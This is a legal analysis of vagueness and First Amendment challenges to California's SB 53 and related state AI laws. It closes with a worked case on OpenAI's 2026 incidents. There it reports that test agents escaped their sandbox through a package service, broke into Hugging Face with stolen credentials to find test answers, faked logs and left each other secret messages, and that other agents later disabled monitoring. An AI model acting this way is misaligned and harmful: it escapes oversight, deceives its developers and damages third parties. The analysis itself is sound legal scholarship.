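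Justice Neil Gorsuch doubts that civil laws deserve the looser vagueness standard. Concurring alone in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), he pointed out that many civil penalties are now harsher than criminal ones. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would give a developer some reason to cite his concurrence, but it isn't binding.

### "Materially detrimental" to a child

A recent ruling on children's data should worry California's lawyers most. A 2022 state law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, bars online businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they know, or have reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the law took effect. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Judge Smith, 2026), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court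 that covers California, held that "materially detrimental" was probably too vague and kept a preliminary injunction against the provisions that used it.

The state argued that the phrase plainly meant meaningful harm, and gave examples such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. Smith thought these examples were too easy. The legislators had given no guidance on harder cases, which were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users could also be liable because of one child's reaction.

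The state argued that another disputed phrase, the "best interests of children", should have the meaning it has in family law. Smith disagreed, because a family judge applies that standard to one child after hearing the evidence, while a website has to decide in advance what suits every child who might visit.

A developer could use this reasoning against SB 53, where "material" is also undefined and the state would probably want to borrow its meaning from securities law. That borrowing is easier to defend, though, because companies already have to decide in advance which facts would matter to a large class of investors. The harms in SB 53 are also much narrower than a child's "well-being", since the definition covers only large-scale casualties and property damage. Unlike the Ninth Circuit, a court reading SB 53 would mostly know which harms count, but it would not know how likely those harms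 have to be.

Striking down a term doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a law. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, lists several duties that the ruling released from the injunction, including strict default privacy settings. She also notes that similar phrases in other states' laws are now open to challenge. A ruling against "catastrophic risk" would have the same effect. Illinois courts can ignore a California court's interpretation of the phrase, but a federal appeals court's view that nearly identical words violate the U.S. Constitution would be harder to ignore, even though it wouldn't bind them.

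### What can save a term

A number is the surest way to make a definition less vague, but it clarifies only the part it measures. The threshold of 50 casualties, for example, does not clarify what "material" means.

A state-of-mind requirement can also help a law survive a vagueness challenge, if it concerns facts. Smith contrasted the children's law with a federal ban on possessing a cold medicine ingredient while having reasonable cause to believe that someone will make illegal drugs from it, which depends on whether the defendant knew suspicious facts. "Reason to know" didn't save the children's law because a company can't have reason to know that a harm is "materially detrimental" if it can't tell what those words mean. SB 53's good-faith exception for false statements works better because it could protect a developer that honestly adopted a sensible reading of "catastrophic risk" that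 turned out to be wrong.

A binding rule can also cure vagueness. Colorado's new AI law requires rules explaining the term "materially influence" by January 2027, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. New York's AI office could probably issue a similar rule for "material risk", but California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power to make such rules.

A rule that clarifies a vague term gives fair notice only for later conduct. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside Federal Communications Commission orders that applied a 2004 policy to broadcasts from 2002 and 2003. Under the policy, even a brief expletive or moment of nudity could be indecent. The Court found that the broadcasters had no fair notice of this, and the orders it set aside included fines of nearly $1.24 million against ABC and its affiliates. It didn't decide whether the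 policy itself was too vague. A developer could therefore lose a dispute over what "material risk" means but still avoid a penalty for what it did before the court ruled.

### Narrowing a term to avoid striking it down

Courts prefer to save a constitutionally doubtful law if they can. Under the canon of constitutional avoidance, if a law has two reasonable readings and one raises a serious constitutional problem, the judge chooses the other. Judges justify this by presuming that legislators meant to stay within the Constitution and would rather keep part of a law than lose it all.

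In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), a former chief executive of Enron argued that a federal ban on schemes to deprive people of "honest services" was too vague. The Supreme Court limited the ban to bribes and kickbacks, which earlier cases had treated as its core. This helped Skilling, since prosecutors hadn't accused him of taking either. Three justices would have held the ban too vague to enforce against him.

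California's courts also narrow vague statutes. In *People v. Heitzman* (1994), prosecutors charged a woman after her elderly father died of neglect in a house where her brothers looked after him. The statute covered "any person" who permits an elder to suffer. The California Supreme Court thought this was too vague as written, so it limited the crime to people who already had a legal duty to control the abuser. The daughter had no such duty, so the case against her ended.

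Developers often challenge state laws in federal court, where it is harder to save a vague term by reading it narrowly. A federal judge can adopt a narrow reading of a state statute if the words readily allow it, but California's courts don't have to follow that reading. The Attorney General's promise to enforce the law sensibly isn't enough either, since a later Attorney General could drop that promise. The Ninth Circuit's best option might be to ask the California Supreme Court what "material risk" means before deciding whether the phrase is too vague.

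### Lenity and civil penalties

The rule of lenity is an older and weaker protection. If a judge has tried every other interpretive tool and still can't resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute, the judge adopts the reading that favors the defendant. Lenity can also apply in a civil case when the same words define a crime, because they must have the same meaning in both kinds of case. The Supreme Court applied it that way in *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), a tax refund suit over a kit for turning a pistol into a rifle. SB 53 creates no crimes, so a developer can't invoke lenity this way.

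The remaining argument is that lenity should cover civil penalties in their own right. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), a man had failed to file five yearly reports on time, covering 272 entries for foreign bank accounts. The government sought $10,000 per entry, or $2.72 million. The Court ruled five to four that the penalty applied per report, which reduced the total to $50,000. Gorsuch's opinion also relied on lenity, but only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined that part.

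The same kind of counting problem could arise under SB 53. If a developer publishes one defective framework that covers ten models, the maximum penalty is $1 million if the framework counts as one violation and $10 million if each model counts separately. Lenity would favor the lower figure, but California's courts may not apply it. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the Attorney General sought civil penalties from companies whose faucets leached lead into tap water. The companies argued that a faucet isn't a "source of drinking water". The California Supreme Court disagreed, and observed that courts generally give a broad reading to civil laws that protect the public. A developer would therefore do better to argue about the words "per violation" than to rely on lenity.

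### Publishing a risk assessment

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish documents, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make anyone speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards courts use.

| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
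| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show how a state law can belong in the first row. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial court had upheld it under *Zauderer*. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it made companies address politically charged topics in the state's own terms. The appeals court suggested that a law requiring companies only to disclose their existing policies could be acceptable.

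The other decision came earlier in NetChoice's case. The children's law also required companies to write reports assessing the risk that their products would expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports weren't commercial speech, since companies had to "opine on" a contested question. Companies had to give the state copies on request but didn't have to publish them. So confidentiality won't fully protect SB 53's reports to the Office of Emergency Services from a compelled-speech challenge.

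Courts have upheld some required risk disclosures and blocked others. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's cell phone radiation notice in 2019 under *Zauderer*, but courts have since blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights* reports that in January 2026, judges hearing a challenge to California's climate disclosure laws focused on whether those laws compel speech and whether that speech is commercial.

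A developer challenging SB 53 would rely on the 2024 rulings. Whether a model could escape human control is disputed, and a company required to discuss "catastrophic risk" arguably has to adopt the state's view of it. The state would answer that SB 53 concerns deaths and damage from the company's own product, whereas the children's law made websites judge whether other people's speech was harmful. A framework also describes the developer's own policy, which is close to what the court in *X Corp.* thought a state could require.

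The state could strengthen its case by reading the publishing duties narrowly. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. On a narrow reading, the company must report what it tested, what it found and which thresholds it had set, but it doesn't have to say that any risk is "catastrophic" in the state's sense. The company would be reporting facts about what it did, so the requirement would look more like the disclosure rule in *Zauderer* and less like a compelled opinion. The meaning of "catastrophic risk" would then matter less for the published documents and more for false statements and retaliation suits.

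### xAI against California

In December 2025 xAI sued over another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, forced it to reveal trade secrets and used terms that were too vague. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj 2026) called the complaint a preview of later challenges.

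Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models. xAI argued that the state really aimed to remove bias from training data, but the language it quoted came from a labor group that supported the bill, not from any legislator or the bill's text. Bernal was inclined to apply *Zauderer*, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, which wasn't enough for an injunction.

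On vagueness, Bernal noted that the law follows the words "high-level summary" with a list of 12 topics. The list isn't complete, but a law can be clear enough without any list. xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but it used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint and hadn't alleged that the industry found it ambiguous. Bernal postponed deciding whether "training" data differs from "development" data, because that would require evidence about legislative intent and industry usage. He also declined to decide whether the law covers systems licensed from others, because xAI hadn't shown that it had any.

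This approach would help the state defend SB 53. Anthropic used the term "catastrophic risks" in its own safety policy two years before SB 53 passed, so it would struggle to claim that it did not know what the phrase meant. It could reply that a company can use a phrase loosely without knowing what a court would decide it covers.

xAI appealed. In July, the Attorney General told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, also urged a relaxed standard. A ruling that training-data summaries are not commercial speech would put SB 53 in serious danger, because it is easier to connect training data to a customer's choice of chatbot than the risk of a nerve agent attack.

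### xAI against Colorado

xAI's second suit, filed in April 2026, attacked a Colorado law that required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists claims about speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. xAI said that building a model is an "expressive act" and that terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department moved to join on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated equal protection.

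No court had ruled on any of these claims when the legislature replaced the law. The judge had paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) stresses that the pause was not a decision on the merits. Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower replacement on May 14. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI attacked, which may end some or all of the claims. LawFuel reported that the suit remained open and that the pause covered the new law too. A lawyer therefore can't cite the Colorado case as a holding that an AI term is vague, but can cite it as evidence that a lawsuit can persuade legislators to rewrite one.

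### The December 2025 order

The Justice Department was carrying out a presidential order. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directed federal officials to act against state AI laws in the meantime:

- The Attorney General was to create a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court.
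- The Secretary of Commerce was to list "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
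- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

The Colorado case was the first the Justice Department had joined against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier AI laws by early December 2026. Meanwhile, states passed more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois enacted its frontier law seven months after the order.

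The order can't displace any of these laws by itself. Under the Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and a president's policy is none of these. President George W. Bush had directed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, to comply with an international court's judgment, but Texas limited repeat appeals. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not override those limits without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even though a treaty bound the United States to comply with the judgment. Trump's order applies only "consistent with applicable law". Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* likewise concludes that creating the task force doesn't change any company's legal duties.

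A valid federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. EPIC's broader claim that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), is therefore too strong as a general rule about agencies. But since *Loper Bright*, courts decide for themselves whether Congress gave an agency that power, and neither commission named in the order has clear authority over frontier models.

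The task force could also argue that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument harder to win. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

Congress could preempt the state laws directly. A House draft from June would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Lawyers would then argue about what "targeting" and "development" mean.

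### Is "foreseeable and material risk" too vague?

A developer's best precedent is probably *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court struck that clause down. To apply it, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and then decide how much danger was enough. The Court thought that the uncertain estimate and the uncertain threshold together made the law unpredictable.

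SB 53 arguably has the same two problems. A developer has to imagine how people will use a model, and then guess how likely a disaster must be before the model's risk is "material". Suppose the developer's experts put the yearly chance of a disaster between 0.001 and 1 percent, and its lawyers think the legal cutoff could be between 0.01 and 1 percent. The developer can't tell whether the risk exceeds the cutoff, and the Attorney General can choose whom to sue. Since the law also compels speech, the developer would ask for the strictest version of the vagueness test.

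The state has a good answer in *Johnson* itself. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. It objected to measuring the risk of an imaginary crime. An SB 53 case would usually concern a particular model, with test results and internal estimates. Negligence law already makes companies judge foreseeable risks without a numerical threshold, and large frontier developers can afford good lawyers. They also write their own frameworks, including the thresholds, so a company accused of breaking its framework would struggle to argue that it had no notice of what was required.

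The state would probably defeat a vagueness challenge to the phrase "catastrophic risk" as a whole, because the phrase clearly covers many cases, such as a model that reliably helps novices make a nerve agent. A developer penalized for a particular statement would have a better chance. If it had denied any catastrophic risk because it put the yearly chance at only 0.01 percent, it could plausibly argue that the law gave it no notice that so small a chance might count. A court could avoid the constitutional question by applying the good-faith exception.

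The threat of a vagueness ruling could still affect how courts read "material." A judge worried about fair notice might require some minimum probability, however large the possible disaster. But this narrower reading wouldn't necessarily be clearer, because a minimum that no court or agency has stated gives a developer little more warning than the word "material" does now.

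## A worked case: OpenAI's 2026 security incidents under California law

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's emergency office and several commentators think SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. A watchdog group separately accuses OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Two November lawsuits in San Francisco may lead a judge to interpret some of the same words.

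### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. They had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers without internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the sandbox had one indirect link to the outside, an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and used stolen credentials, among other methods, to get in.

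Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, puts the number at about 700, out of 1,200 that had found a message board where agents left notes for each other. A letter to OpenAI from several state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions.

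### Three kinds of incident that require harm

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and a frontier developer must report any of them to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so lawyers in those states will study any California ruling on the definition.

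| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | Limited financial harm |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Probably a loss of control, but no reported injury |
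| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The state would have a weak argument that the attack fits the second kind. It might say that one catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack, materialized and caused some harm. But the legislators made the casualties or the $1 billion loss part of the risk itself, so a cyberattack that causes a small loss is a different, lesser event.

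The act does not define "loss of control". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which seems to fit agents that nobody at OpenAI knew were attacking another company. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, suggested a narrower reading to state legislators on August 10. He said that whether control was lost depends on several factors, including whether the model was still pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. OpenAI could argue under the first factor that its agents never stopped working on their assigned test.

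Neither definition would make the attack reportable without an injury. The California State Assembly committee's analysis describes amendments that narrowed some incident categories to events that actually cause harm, so a judge could hardly treat the injury requirement as an oversight.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The fourth kind covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The state would have to prove this, and also that the model did it outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

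The first requirement depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, which developed the models, so breaking into Hugging Face doesn't meet it. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the test, and noted that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Stronger evidence came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is deceptive in the everyday sense. OpenAI could answer that software can't deceive anyone without intent, but the legislators wrote "techniques", which describes a method more than a state of mind. OpenAI would have a better argument if the agents had altered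 the logs to fool the software that scored the test rather than the people or systems monitoring them.

Similar break-ins at Anthropic probably don't meet this requirement. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy there, told the same hearing that an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, so the models hadn't broken out of a sandbox. Nothing in her account suggests they deceived Anthropic. She also said that one of the models wasn't a frontier model. If it fell below the 10^26 threshold, SB 53's incident rules don't apply to it.

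On the second requirement, KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports their reading. The exclusion applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," and "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox. If any evaluation qualified for the exclusion, the quoted words would have no effect.

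OpenAI's best reply is that a hacking test measures whether agents can get around security controls, so agents that got around OpenAI's own controls were doing what was being tested. Lindsay's testimony makes that harder to argue, because he described the agents' way of passing information between test runs as "improvised", which suggests that nobody designed the test to produce it.

### Whether the attack showed increased catastrophic risk

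Arnold and Llerena consider the last requirement the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and caused little financial loss, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase risk somewhat.

The contrary reading relies on the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The agents did both, so the attack differed from a catastrophe mainly in scale. The statute also uses the word "demonstrates", and an event can demonstrate a danger without causing much damage. If the fourth kind of incident required serious harm, it would add little to the second.

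The state could quote OpenAI's own witness, Lindsay, who told legislators that AI now enables attackers to carry out whole cyberattacks autonomously and called the Hugging Face attack a real-world example. He also said three unusual conditions had combined: the improvised channel, a highly persistent internal model, and tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI would argue that these conditions don't represent normal use and so don't show that its products became more dangerous. That argument has limited force because catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "development" as well as its deployment.

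A judge would also have to apply materiality twice, because a catastrophic risk must already be "material" and the incident must show that it has "materially increased". Suppose OpenAI's engineers had put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar autonomous cyberattack at 0.05 percent before July and at 0.2 percent afterward. That fourfold increase seems material, but if the judge thinks a 0.2 percent risk is too small to be material, it isn't a catastrophic risk and its increase doesn't count.

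The judge would also need a baseline for comparing the risk. The attack may not have made the models more dangerous than they were the day before, but it showed that they were more dangerous than OpenAI had assumed. The word "demonstrates" better fits the comparison with OpenAI's assumptions, since an incident report is useful mainly when the state learns something new from it.

Based on the facts public in July, the commentators were probably right that OpenAI had no duty to report. The faked logs give the state a reasonable argument that it did, but the state could still easily lose on the question of increased risk.

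A later incident fits parts of the definition better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. The state would still have to prove deception and increased risk. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

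### What the officials' view is worth

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said in answer to legislators' questions that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then listed the thresholds as she understood them, which concerned computing, spending, casualties and damage. Neither mentioned deception. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable.

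Under *Yamaha*, a court would probably give Snow's answer little weight. It helps that he is a senior official and spoke in the act's first year, but he gave no reasons, the public had no chance to comment, and he spoke before METR described the faked logs. The Attorney General's office isn't bound by his view either.

Snow's answer could still protect OpenAI from a penalty. A judge would hesitate to punish a company for not filing a report that the office that receives such reports had publicly said it didn't need.

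Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack because several "pathways" could trigger that bill. The comparison implies that SB 53 did not cover the attack. California judges generally disregard one legislator's statements about a law after it passes, so Wiener's view would help OpenAI more in public debate than in court.

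If the attack was reportable, the parties would also argue over when OpenAI discovered it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The 15-day reporting period could start with the first odd log entry, Hugging Face's message, or the day OpenAI understood that its agents had deceived it. For the attack itself, Hugging Face's message seems the most sensible starting point, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had harmed another company and had good reason to investigate how.

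### The amendment OpenAI asked for

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls this the first such request from a major AI lab. The legislative session was in its final days, and Politico reported the changes might come too late.

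The proposed wording would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. The agents bypassed another company's security in search of confidential test answers, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether they were deceptive or how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe. The wording wouldn't cover the October incident, in which agents disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because OpenAI isn't a third party. Only the second part of the request concerned that kind of conduct.

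In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes an expert who thought the costs might fall harder on OpenAI's competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motives, its request is poor evidence that the existing law doesn't cover such attacks.

### The company's own framework as a legal text

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a judge may have to interpret a company's wording as well as the legislature's. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments.

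The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. OpenAI rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal system that predates SB 53. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI also said the model had shown no such ability in tests.

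OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI says it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

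No rule specifies how a California court should interpret a safety framework. The closest analogy is probably contract law, where judges read an uncertain term against the party that wrote it if other methods of interpretation fail. That would hurt OpenAI, which wrote the framework and could have changed it. A judge might also distrust an explanation that OpenAI published only when it released the model, much as courts distrust an agency's view that first appears during a lawsuit.

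The contract model isn't a perfect fit, because no customer negotiated the framework and the remedy is a penalty. If judges always chose the strictest reading, companies would promise as little as possible in their frameworks. A fairer approach would be to read the text as an informed reader would have understood it when OpenAI published it.

It was also unclear which document counted. In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it said was its framework for SB 53. The document describes four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, which has none.

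The Midas Project's second accusation was that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which the group says doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance (*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

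OpenAI's wording gives it some discretion. It wrote that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and described most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. Its chapter on risk assessment describes how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a new tier, but doesn't mention publishing the result.

SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. OpenAI may have broken that duty if it assigned tiers and kept them private, or broken the framework if it never assigned them. Its best defense is that the evaluations it published were the required assessments under another name. That could work for cyber risk, which both documents cover. It's less convincing for loss of control, and "where appropriate and practicable" is a weak excuse for not assigning any tiers across three releases.

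The framework could also give the state a way to penalize OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without proving that the attack was reportable. OpenAI wrote that it has measures to monitor for potential safety incidents, and that it investigates and remedies them "as appropriate". Bonta alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If he proved this, he could argue that OpenAI didn't follow its own incident plan.

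OpenAI would answer that the framework's risk assessment and mitigation processes apply to models it has "deployed externally", and to internal ones only "in some cases". That might exclude the unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol would be harder to exclude because it belonged to a family OpenAI had already begun to release. OpenAI's phrase "in some cases" could therefore matter more than any of the legislature's definitions.

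### The Attorney General's suit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its testing, and obstructed his investigation. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

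OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and cooperated with Bonta's office.

The complaint's title page cites the UCL and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53, and Bonta refers only to "violations of California law" in his opening paragraphs. He may still rely on SB 53, because a plaintiff can identify the laws it borrows under the UCL later in the complaint. He can also amend the complaint once without the court's permission if he does so early enough.

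One of his allegations closely resembles SB 53's fourth kind of incident. According to Boone, he wrote that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If a judge found this true of the July agents, the state would have met most of the first requirement without mentioning SB 53.

The UCL claim could succeed without SB 53. The court would ask whether OpenAI's statements about secure sandboxes and robust monitoring were likely to deceive the public, and would have to decide what a reasonable reader would understand "secure" and "robust" to mean. Bonta has a stronger case on any specific statement, such as a claim that staff constantly oversaw the tests.

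Penalties depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The UCL allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control, each counted as one violation, would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. If the court instead counted each person who received a misleading statement, a million Californians could in theory bring the maximum to $2.5 billion, though judges have wide discretion to impose less.

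The nuisance claim depends on different legal terms. California defines a nuisance broadly, as something that injures health or interferes with people's use of property. A public nuisance must affect a whole community or a "considerable number of persons", and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Hugging Face is one company, so Bonta argues that the danger extends to anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The court would have to decide whether a risk of future attacks is itself an interference.

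Bonta will probably cite *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But the lead was already in those homes, while most of the people Bonta describes have not yet suffered an attack.

A ruling on nuisance wouldn't define "material risk" in SB 53, though the two questions overlap. Judges decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, so OpenAI could point to the medical and scientific benefits of its models. A court applying SB 53 would probably not consider those benefits when deciding whether a risk is material. A developer could therefore defeat the nuisance claim and still have to disclose the same risk.

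### Public Citizen's suit

A few days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, alleges that the companies' models have already carried out cyberattacks without human control. Its examples include unauthorized access to an Australian health database and a false report to Philadelphia police. The nonprofits seek an injunction, and the title page names only the UCL, so it is again unclear whether they rely on SB 53.

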